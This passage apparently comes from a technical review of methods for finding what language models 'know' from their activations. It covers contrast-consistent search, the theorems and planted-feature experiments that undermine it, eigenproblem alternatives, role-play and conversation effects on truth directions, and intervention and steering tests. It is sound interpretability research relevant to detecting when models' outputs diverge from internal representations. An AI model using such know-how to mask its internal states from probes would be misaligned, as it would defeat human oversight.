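| Principal component analysis of the same contrast pairs | 70.1% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS scored 12.7 points higher than the models' own answers on T5 but 2.2 points lower on RoBERTa. It also had a small advantage because each probe was scored under whichever interpretation did better, so no probe could score below 50%.

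The researchers had two reasons to think that the probes had found something like truth. First, probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews, for example, had an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets. Second, CCS could stay accurate when the researchers tried to mislead the model. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. They had hoped that the model would continue the pattern of errors, but it behaved similarly when the added answers were correct, so the drop may have come from text unlike the model's training data. In the part of the model that reads the question, the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, but in the part that produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The other models mostly ignored the misleading examples, so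 they provided no test.

Principal component analysis (PCA) performed about as well as CCS, which casts some doubt on the view that CCS works because few features other than truth satisfy the rule that the probabilities for the two texts in a pair add up to 1. PCA does not require this. It finds the direction along which data vary most, in this case the differences between the activations for the two texts in each pair.

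### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule is compatible with any set of answers whatsoever. Their first theorem takes an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to every question. It could record whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

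for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the question. The consistency term is then

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − h]² = 0

The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Since h is either 0 or 1, this term is always 0 too, so every such function achieves the lowest possible loss. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. For 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions.

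Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any desired set of yes-or-no answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one. The new probe gives all the desired answers and has the same loss as the old one.

If the original outputs are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the new ones are 0.2 and 0.7. Each pair misses a total of 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.01 for both. The original confidence term does change, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. It is 0.3² = 0.09 before the replacement and 0.2² = 0.04 after it. Farquhar and colleagues regard this preference for low outputs as an unintended quirk and correct it by using

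min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

This is 0.04 in both cases, since the replacement only rearranges the four numbers.

The theorems cover all possible functions, whereas CCS searches only linear probes of one layer. Farquhar and colleagues state that they have not proved that a linear probe can express a given rival or that training would find it. A probe with thousands of weights could memorise arbitrary answers to a few hundred training questions, but it would fail on new ones, so the rivals that matter are those the model itself represents on every question. Whether CCS returns one of these or the truth depends on the model, the text and the training procedure, and has to be determined by experiment.

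### Random words at the end of a review

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained probes from 50 random starts and compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters.

In the first experiment, each contrast pair consisted of two texts with the same film review, one ending with the claim that its sentiment was "positive" and the other with the claim that it was "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. Before this change, the unsupervised methods predicted sentiment well on Chinchilla, but afterwards they did no better than chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes identified it with 100% accuracy.

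Because both texts contain "Shed", a probe that only detected that word would output 1 for both and fail the test for opposites. To pass, the probe in the first theorem has to combine the added word with the sentiment label, as follows.

| Text ends with | Label | Added word | Label × word | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
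| "positive. Banana" | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The product changes sign within each pair, and averaging the outputs as CCS does gives 1 for every "Shed" question and 0 for every "Banana" question. A weighted sum of the label and the word cannot compute their product, just as a weighted sum could not recover the colour of a disc in Othello. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the layer represents something close to the product along its own direction. Normalisation does not remove that direction, because the product averages zero within the "positive" texts and within the "negative" texts.

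Truth is also a product in this dataset. If a favourable review counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as −1, the completed text is true when the review times the label is 1. The rule does not favour this product over the one that involves a random word, so the search could find either.

The outcome depended on which product was more salient. In a dataset for classifying texts by topic, the correct answer still accounted for more of the variation in Chinchilla's activations than the added word did, so PCA and k-means still found the correct answer. CCS found either the answer or the added word, depending on the random start. The added words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, although some of its CCS probes still tracked them.

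### Alice's stated and implied opinions

The second experiment planted a person's opinion, which is more common in real datasets than questions ending in "Banana". The text introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. A randomly chosen sentence followed the review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The text then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

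On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. The result no longer depended on the CCS probe's random initialization, and it appeared in every layer tested. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce it in Chinchilla and T5. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes predicted her opinion only after several mentions, such as "She says it's clearly positive".

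Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may not track Alice's beliefs. It could be detecting only whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text. Rewording her opinion, for example as "Alice loved it", would help distinguish these two explanations. The probe may instead track which ending is more likely. The text states that everyone copies Alice, so a model trained to predict text should expect the speaker to agree with her.

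The third experiment removed the repeated word. Alice now answered questions about the topic of a text, and the prompt included examples of her answers. In the modified version, she disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers when the text was about a company, but answered correctly otherwise. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give, and the rest predicted the correct one. Nearly all of the probes did well on other topics, so those that predicted Alice's answers had not failed to learn the task.

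This result is less general than the one for stated opinions. PCA and k-means still answered correctly about companies, although the activations also visibly clustered by whether the text was about a company. T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate answers with both prompts. On T5, the CCS probes had mostly learned to separate companies from everything else, even with the ordinary prompt.

The wording also makes it unclear which answer counts as true. Each text ends with a report such as 'Alice says "Choice 1"'. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, the report is accurate when it gives the wrong choice. A probe that tracks Alice's answers could therefore be detecting whether the last sentence is true, while the researchers score it on the topic of the passage. Ending the text with "The correct answer is choice 1" would remove this ambiguity.

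### Wording that should not matter

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, and varied the instructions without planting a feature. The plain version asked whether a given answer was true or false. A second version added advice to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A third attributed the same advice to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain version and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. T5 mostly did no better than chance with any version.

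Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such details, and that without labels nobody can say which prompt is right. The second point is stronger. The instructions may change what the model computes as well as what the search selects. Burns and colleagues had already noted that CCS requires a model to actively evaluate whether its input is true, and a model may do so only when the text calls for it. In their experiments, which used about nine prompts per dataset, CCS was less sensitive to wording than the models' answers were. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the answers.

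Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. The researchers concluded that the consistency condition probably does little.

High agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two methods that use the same activations tend to fail on the same difficult questions. PCA also benefits indirectly from the negation rule, because subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels every feature that has the same value on both, which is half of what the rule requires. Removing the consistency term would be a better test of what it contributes.

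### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem (2025) did this with Llama-2-7b in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using datasets on which CCS works well. The first three datasets in the table contain simple factual statements, and the other two contain reviews. Each figure is an average over 30 random starts.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
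| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which expresses the rule about negation, performs badly by itself, and the term meant as a safeguard accounts for almost all of the method's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency term does badly because it falls into its degenerate solution, where the probe outputs 0.5 for everything. They blocked the two ways the probe can reach that solution exactly. They fixed the length of the probe's weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero, and they removed the directions in which the training activations do not vary. With both changes, the consistency term still scored only between 58% and 74%.

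They attribute this to the search still finding directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the two texts in a pair have projections of 0.01 and 0.005 along one direction, and 2 and −1.9 along another. The sums are 0.015 and 0.1. The consistency term penalises the second direction more because its sum is larger, even though the two projections nearly cancel. Along the first direction, both projections are positive, so the texts are not opposites in any sense.

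The confidence term corrects this by favouring large outputs, which pulls the probe towards directions with high variance. Probes trained on IMDb with the consistency term alone were almost perpendicular to the directions of highest variance. When probes were trained with the confidence term alone, their cosine similarity with the direction of highest variance averaged over 0.5, where 1 means identical. So CCS is biased towards salient features, which explains why it tracked "Banana" and Alice.

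### Solving for every consistent direction

Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to the size of the projections. For a direction w of length 1, let a and b be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair. One version of their method compares the squared sums with the squares of the projections themselves:

Σ(a + b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = 2Σab

where Σ adds up all the pairs. The result is most negative when a and b are large and have opposite signs, which is what a feature that flips between the two texts should look like. It can also be written as wᵀMw, where

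M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊

and the rows of X₊ and X₋ are the activations for the two kinds of text. The direction that minimises this expression is the eigenvector of M with the most negative eigenvalue. A standard calculation finds it exactly, so there is no training and no random start. The calculation also returns all the other eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly it separates the pairs.

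This version still favours salient features. Suppose every pair has projections of 0.1 and −0.1 along one direction, and 2 and −1 along another. Then 2ab is −0.02 for the first direction and −4 for the second, so minimising it selects the second, although only the first obeys the rule exactly. A second version divides Σ(a + b)² by Σ(a² + b²) instead of subtracting one from the other. The ratios are 0 and 0.2, so minimising them selects the first direction. The two versions performed very similarly. Both matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and scored between its best and worst runs where it was unreliable.

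The comparison with PCA shows that the rule can contribute something after all. PCA of the differences maximises

Σ(a − b)² = Σ(a² + b²) − 2Σab

so a direction can score highly just because both texts vary a lot along it, even if their values are unrelated. The first eigenproblem keeps only the last term. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer itself, the two methods had similar accuracy on most datasets. When they read them at the full stop after the answer, PCA fell to 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the eigenproblem scored 93%, 99% and 93%. In those three cases a direction for truth was present, but it came second or fourth in order of variance. The conclusion that the consistency condition does little therefore holds for some choices of token and dataset but not for others.

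### A rival that nobody planted

The eigenvalues also provide a check that requires no labels. If the contrast pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger in magnitude than the rest. This was true for Amazon reviews, but several eigenvalues had similar magnitudes for datasets on which CCS gave different results from different initializations. On one of these datasets, SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90%.

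Two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, a dataset about cause and effect. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. The contrast pair consists of the same text ending in "choice 1" or "choice 2". The first eigenvector predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time. To find out what it represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme projections. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice "His guests went hungry" had a projection of 3.2, and "His guests were gracious" had one of −2.3. Other examples also had unpleasant choices at one end and pleasant ones at the other.

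The direction appears to track sentiment. Sentiment satisfies the negation rule on COPA because many questions happen to offer one pleasant and one unpleasant answer, so switching between the choices reverses the sentiment. The second eigenvector predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes, at 68%. Llama-2 therefore represented a good deal about the correct answers, but a search that returned only its top-ranked candidate would have missed this information.

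This is the most realistic rival in these experiments because it arose from an existing dataset without manipulation. However, the evidence that it is sentiment comes from reading selected examples, and Schouten and Bloem did not test the direction on texts with known sentiment. They also needed the correct answers to learn that the second eigenvector was the useful one. The eigenvalues can indicate that a dataset contains more than one candidate, but they do not identify the intended one. Even a single large eigenvalue is not conclusive, because a planted opinion that dominated the activations could also produce one.

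In a further experiment, Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each statement about a city, naming the right or wrong country, with or without "not". They found three perpendicular directions, which separated true statements from false ones, right countries from wrong ones, and sentences with "not" from those without it. If the right country and the absence of "not" each count as 1, and the wrong country and the presence of "not" each count as −1, truth is the product of the other two features. Llama-2 thus has a separate direction for a product of two features, which a linear probe for "Banana" would need.

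Negation can mislead a probe more simply if the probe responds to the presence of an extra word rather than to its meaning. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tested for this by applying CCS to pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models and replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models whose activations had consistently separated the two kinds of statement, this replacement worsened the scores, so the meaning of "not" had contributed to the result. The test does not show that the probes had found truth, because adding "not" to an insult usually reverses both its truth and its harmfulness.

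### How many features behave like beliefs

A defender of the method can accept all these rivals and still hope to pick out the truth. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has argued that only a few features in a model will behave like knowledge, so a researcher can list them and work out which one represents what the model knows. Three well-chosen yes-or-no facts could be enough to pick one from a list of eight. COPA suggests how this might work, since a direction for truth was second on its list.

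Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features satisfy the negation rule. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so it satisfies the rule. Adding more rules of logic would rule out few of these sets, because a person's beliefs tend to obey those rules too. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy.

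This argument is based on what would be useful to a model, and the experiments do not count how many belief-like features a model has. In the two experiments with Alice, the prompt described only her and made her opinion prominent. This does not show that a model represents the views of hundreds of people whom the text does not mention. A feature that appears only when the text makes it relevant would not be on the list for an ordinary question.

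Separate evidence suggests that models can represent at least two points of view at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B were given stories about a character with a false belief. Linear probes could recover both the character's belief and the true situation. The representation of the true situation was fairly stable, while that of the character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. This difference could help a researcher tell the two apart by rewording the text and keeping the candidate representation that changes least.

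Role-play is a further test because the model must speak for someone whose beliefs differ from the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on statements labelled true or false, then had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned to play a character, the scores of false statements that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. By comparison, the scores of false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly malicious.

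So a character's beliefs do not simply replace the truth along this direction. The model may still represent those beliefs elsewhere, because the probes read only the direction for which they had labels. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may measure something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear. Consistent with this concern, the false statements that people once believed scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, already well above the average false statement, and rose only to 0.43 afterward.

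Longer conversations can have a much larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labelled questions to find a direction for factual answers in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones along this direction. This suggests that the direction represented which answer the model ought to give, which is usually the true one.

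They then added opposite-day texts to the probe's training data to find a direction that this trick would not reverse. The new direction still failed in conversations where the model played a role. In one conversation, the model came to describe itself as a god, and the direction reversed on questions related to the conversation, while basic scientific facts kept roughly their original scores. Replaying a script that another model had written was enough to cause similar changes.

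Lampinen and colleagues used labels throughout, so we can't expect a search without labels to do better on this point. Their result also complicates the plan to inspect a short list. A researcher might correctly identify the direction for truth by checking it against known facts, but the same direction could give the wrong reading on the subject under discussion while still scoring those facts correctly. The researcher would have to check it with questions on that subject, which may be the questions nobody has labels for.

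## Intervention tests: whether the network uses what the search finds

A direction may give correct readings on every subject and still have no effect on what the network does. For example, a network that predicts the next position x and momentum p of a weight on a spring might have a layer that holds the four numbers x, p, x² and p². A probe that computes half the sum of x² and p² reads the energy exactly, and the result stays constant along every trajectory. But the next position and momentum are weighted sums of x and p, so the later layers can predict them without using x² and p². Such features can arise as by-products because a layer of nonlinear units computes many functions of its inputs, and a probe can often combine these into a quantity that the later layers don't use.

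An intervention tests for this by changing the activations and comparing the new output with a prediction. In an interchange, the researcher takes one input and a second, the donor, and gives the first input the donor's value along the direction in question. If u is that direction, with length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h + [u · h(donor) − u · h] u

Let the input be x = 1 and p = 0, with activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and energy ½. Let the donor be x = 2 and p = 0, with activations (2, 0, 4, 0) and energy 2. The energy direction is (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, so the interchange produces (1, 0, 2.5, 1.5). The probe's output becomes 2, the donor's energy, but the later layers still receive x = 1 and p = 0, so the prediction stays the same. No real state has x = 1 and x² = 2.5, and a network's response to such impossible combinations may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

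One can also erase a direction by removing the activations' component along it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports three such tests on directions associated with a model giving up its answer. Erasing directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the lower score was statistically significant. Erasing one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced how often the model changed its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Erasure is hard to interpret when it does a lot of damage, as with the "value neurons" of language models. It is more informative to test a specific prediction, such as which moves Othello-GPT should predict after one disc's owner is changed.

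Any large enough change to a network's activations alters its output, so researchers compare the direction with random ones of equal length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds two stricter controls: directions computed after shuffling the labels, and directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls shifted it by about 0. However, a random direction is easy to outperform. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/64 along any given direction, so almost any feature the network uses will have a larger effect.

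### Energy in networks that predict motion

*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) applied the interchange test to conserved quantities. Liao and Cao trained small networks of fewer than 100,000 parameters each to predict the next state of simulated systems, including a pendulum, an electrical circuit, a particle orbiting a centre, and a wave. They froze each network and fitted a linear probe to the known energy or angular momentum by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Because the probes were supervised, the results concern features that match the true quantity, whether or not a search without labels would have found them.

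For many pairs of inputs and donors, they replaced the input's component along the probe's direction with the donor's and ran the rest of the network for one step. They measured τ, the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in the conserved quantity between donor and input. τ is close to 1 if the output follows the donor's value and close to 0 if the output is unrelated to it. As controls, they repeated the test with random directions and with probes fitted to shuffled labels.

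They calculated τ for two outputs. One was the network's own prediction of the next state. The other usually came from a small new output layer trained to compute the conserved quantity or something equivalent from the same frozen activations. For the pendulum, this layer computed the largest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on its energy.

| System | Quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the new output |
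|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle orbiting a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Wave on 32 points | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that predicts how fluids move. A recurrent network and a transformer that read a short history of the pendulum also gave the same pattern. Their τ was 0.02 for the next state, and 0.79 and 0.70 for the new output.

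Liao and Cao conclude that whether a network uses a conserved quantity depends on its training objective. Predicting the energy or the turning point requires one, but predicting the next state does not, because the current position and velocity already determine it. But in most of these tests the original network never changed. A new layer that computes the turning point from fixed activations must use something that varies with energy, so a positive τ was close to guaranteed. The result is mainly a check that the probe's direction can carry information about energy to an output that needs it.

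The wave is an exception because it involved two separately trained networks. A probe read energy with an R² of only 0.13 from the network trained to predict the next state, but 0.99 from the one trained to output energy. The training objective affected whether energy was linearly readable, so the 0.99 in the table can't describe a feature that the next-state network contained but didn't use.

The zeros for the next state are also weaker evidence than they appear. A pendulum's energy stays the same if its angle and velocity both change sign. If the data contain swings in both directions equally often, energy has no correlation with either of the numbers the network outputs. Replacing the whole layer with the donor's activations would then change the prediction completely but still give a τ of about 0. The same symmetry affects the other quantities in the table. Comparing the energy of the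 predicted state with the donor's energy would avoid the problem.

This may also explain the rule Liao and Cao propose for when an intervention changes the next-state prediction. They found that it changed for quantities that are weighted sums of the outputs, such as linear momentum, but not for nonlinear quantities, such as energy. They treat the effect in the linear cases as a side effect of the algebra, not as evidence that the network uses the quantity. For the momentum of two masses joined by a spring, they report a τ of −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere −0.69. When they replaced the output with a nonlinear function of the momentum, τ rose to 0.60. They attribute the rise to the algebra alone, but the replacement also changed the objective, because the new output required the momentum.

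A single direction can also miss information that the network stores more than once. In pendulum networks with 8 to 64 units, the probe's R² stayed at 0.97 or 0.98, while τ for the new output rose from 0.61 at 8 units to 0.70 at 16 and then fell to 0.19 at 64. Liao and Cao attribute the fall to redundancy, because overwriting one copy leaves the others in place. The estimate of τ also depends on how it is calculated. A more conservative calculation reduced the pendulum's τ from 0.97 to 0.17, still significantly above 0.

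In another experiment, twelve models solved a task that also allowed a misleading shortcut. Probes recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models had an accuracy of 0.14 and the other six 1.00, and the difference between the two τ values predicted which group each model was in. This difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, but mostly because the two groups were so far apart. It is harder to tell whether the measure can rank models that rely on a shortcut to varying degrees.

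### Agents that choose the worse action

A more direct test of use is to compare a probe's output with what the agent does at the same moment. Luo and colleagues did this with three language models in two environments. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to cross a 5 × 5 map and sees only the four cells next to it, though its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, it has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction.

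For Grid, they calculated the shortest remaining path after each of the four possible moves, treating unseen cells as free, and trained a linear probe to predict these distances from the activations at the end of the prompt. For WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each of several products it might click, and used the average reward as that product's label. A linear probe then predicted which of two products had the higher average reward. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how often the probe and the agent each preferred the better action.

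| Environment and model | Probe right | Agent right | Agent wrong but probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 62.3% | 37.5% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 48.7% | 43.9% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 55.2% | 39.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.2% | 49.9% | 39.8% |

In Grid, the agent was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of states. In many of the agents' failures, an agent went back and forth between two cells even though its prompt recorded the obstacle. The activations therefore contained enough information to choose better.

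That is a weaker claim than saying the model had computed which move was better. The labels came from a path-finding program, and other probes showed that the activations contain a nearly complete map, so the value probe may have combined facts about the map that the model never combined. The probe found the right move even where the route had to go around a known obstacle, so it was doing more than measuring straight-line distance. Training the same probe on a plain list of the map's cells would show how much of this computation the model had already done.

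Luo and colleagues then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, towards the action the probe preferred. This had little effect in most layers, even when they made the push larger. They got a more consistent response by learning how activations change when values change. In Grid, they compared prompts that were identical except that one cell was marked as either free or blocked, and fitted a matrix B that minimises

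Σ ‖Δh − B Δv‖²

plus a penalty on large entries. Here Δv is the change in the four values that the probe reads, and Δh is the change in the activations. A desired change in value then gives the push B Δv. In later layers this shifted the models' preferences more reliably than random directions or versions of B with the correspondence scrambled.

Applying the push while the agents played raised success in Grid from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for the largest. It also raised average rewards in WebShop by 0.03 to 0.09. Some of the gain in Grid may have come from a second change, since the researchers replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-rated legal move.

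### Fitting a value function to an agent's actions

The probes in Grid learned the correct values, which may differ from the agent's own. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the agent's actions as labels instead. They recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 × 9 map where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each state s, they averaged the activations over all visits to get a vector φ(s), and assumed that the agent's value is a weighted sum g(s) = θ · φ(s). They also assumed that the agent chooses action a with probability

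P(a | s) = exp g(sₐ) / Σ exp g(s_b)

where sₐ is the state that a leads to and the sum covers all four actions b. If moving up leads to a state worth 1 and the other moves lead to states worth 0, the agent moves up 48% of the time. They then chose the θ that made the recorded actions most probable.

Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour of this kind is compatible with any value function if the rewards are unknown. That result does not apply to the formula because an action matters only through the state it leads to, which amounts to assuming that all four actions earn the same immediate reward. The actions then determine the differences in value between states, but adding 5 to every state's value would not change the behaviour. The model also assumes that the agent compares only the next states, without planning an explicit route, and that its randomness has this particular form.

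On states held out from training, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of the actions the model took without reasoning and 45.2% of those it took after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four actions. The fit is little evidence that the activations represent these values. The map has only 142 states and φ has thousands of dimensions, so the weighted sum can give almost any value to each state it was trained on. Held-out states can also lead to states whose values the training has already set. A table with one adjustable number per state might therefore predict the actions just as well.

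In a separate experiment on a four-room map, replacing the agent's actions with those of an optimal planner raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. Okcu and colleagues take this kind of result to mean that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour does. A planner's choices are also easier to predict for the simpler reason that they follow from a single value function by construction, while the agent's include random variation.

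The "belief-action gap" measures how much value the chosen action loses compared with the best action, given where probes indicate the agent believes it is. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, although the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. The fall suggests that reasoning makes actions more consistent with the agent's values. But the researchers fitted separate value functions before and after reasoning, and the gap tends to be smaller under a function that predicts the actions better.

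One experiment edited the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which a nonlinear probe could predict how decided the agent was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the action chosen in that decision in 20.8% of cases. By contrast, adding one sentence that recommended the runner-up action always changed the choice when the eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

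Okcu and colleagues caution that the failed edits do not show that the network ignores the information. The rest of the reasoning stayed in the prompt, where the model could still read its earlier conclusions. They also never pushed along θ, so they did not test whether the agent uses the fitted values.

### Separating two classes and changing the answer

Pushing along a probe's direction can fail even when the network uses the concept. A probe is trained to separate the classes as well as possible, so it can give weight to units unrelated to the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings that applies equally well to a layer with two units.

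Suppose the first unit, x₁, averages 1.5 when a statement is true and −1.5 when it is false, while the second, x₂, averages 0 in both cases. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02 and x₂ a variance of 0.15. Their covariance is −0.30, so when noise pushes x₁ up, x₂ tends to go down. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ therefore cancels some of the noise. The variance of the sum is

1.02 + 4 · 0.15 − 4 · 0.30 = 0.42

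and the class averages are still 3 apart. They are now 4.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.0 for x₁ alone. The best probe has weights (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the unit that carries no information about truth.

Suppose the rest of the network outputs "true" whenever x₁ is positive. To change a typical false statement with x₁ = −1.5 into a typical true one, a researcher has to raise x₁ by 3. This takes a step of length 3 along (1, 0). Along the probe's direction, it takes a step of (3, 6), which has length 6.7 and pushes x₂ more than 15 standard deviations from its average. This would badly disrupt anything else that depends on x₂. If the network's output instead depended on x₁ + 2x₂, the probe's direction would be the most efficient one, so researchers cannot choose the direction from separation alone.

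*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) noted this problem early in work on truthful answers, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that the difference between class averages had more effect on outputs than the direction of a trained classifier. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between these two choices using

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

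where Σ is the covariance within the classes, Δμ is the difference between their averages and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction like (1, 2) in the example, and a very large one gives (1, 0). They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

In three language models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for pushing was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. Pushing along the best probe changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along that difference for truthfulness, but about as much for sentiment. A probe and the difference between averages can also point in nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found average cosine similarities between the two of 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases,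 and 0.80 in a fourth where the classes overlapped more.

Units or directions that barely vary make the problem worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary least-squares probe gives each principal direction of the activations the weight

covariance with the label / variance

Suppose a direction has a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the label. Ordinary regression gives it a weight of 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10. A direction the network really uses, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance, and with a constant of 0.1 the weights become about 0.01 and 0.45.

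They tested this on Llama-2-7B by exchanging the component for birth year between people born in different decades. The least-squares probe decoded birth years most accurately, but exchanging its component left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no exchange. Exchanging a ridge probe's component reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved with a direction trained for the exchange. They chose the ridge penalty that worked best in this test, so choosing it required knowing what the output should become.

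Searches by invariance can also end up in directions that barely vary, as CCS did with only its consistency term. There is a partial remedy that needs no labels. Haufe and colleagues multiply a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, which gives the direction in which the activations change as the probe's reading changes. In the two-unit example, with equally many true and false statements, x₁ has a total variance of 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so the result is

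(3.27 · 1 − 0.30 · 2, −0.30 · 1 + 0.15 · 2) = (2.67, 0)

This is the direction (1, 0), recovered from the probe and unlabelled activations.

### Impostors that also change behaviour

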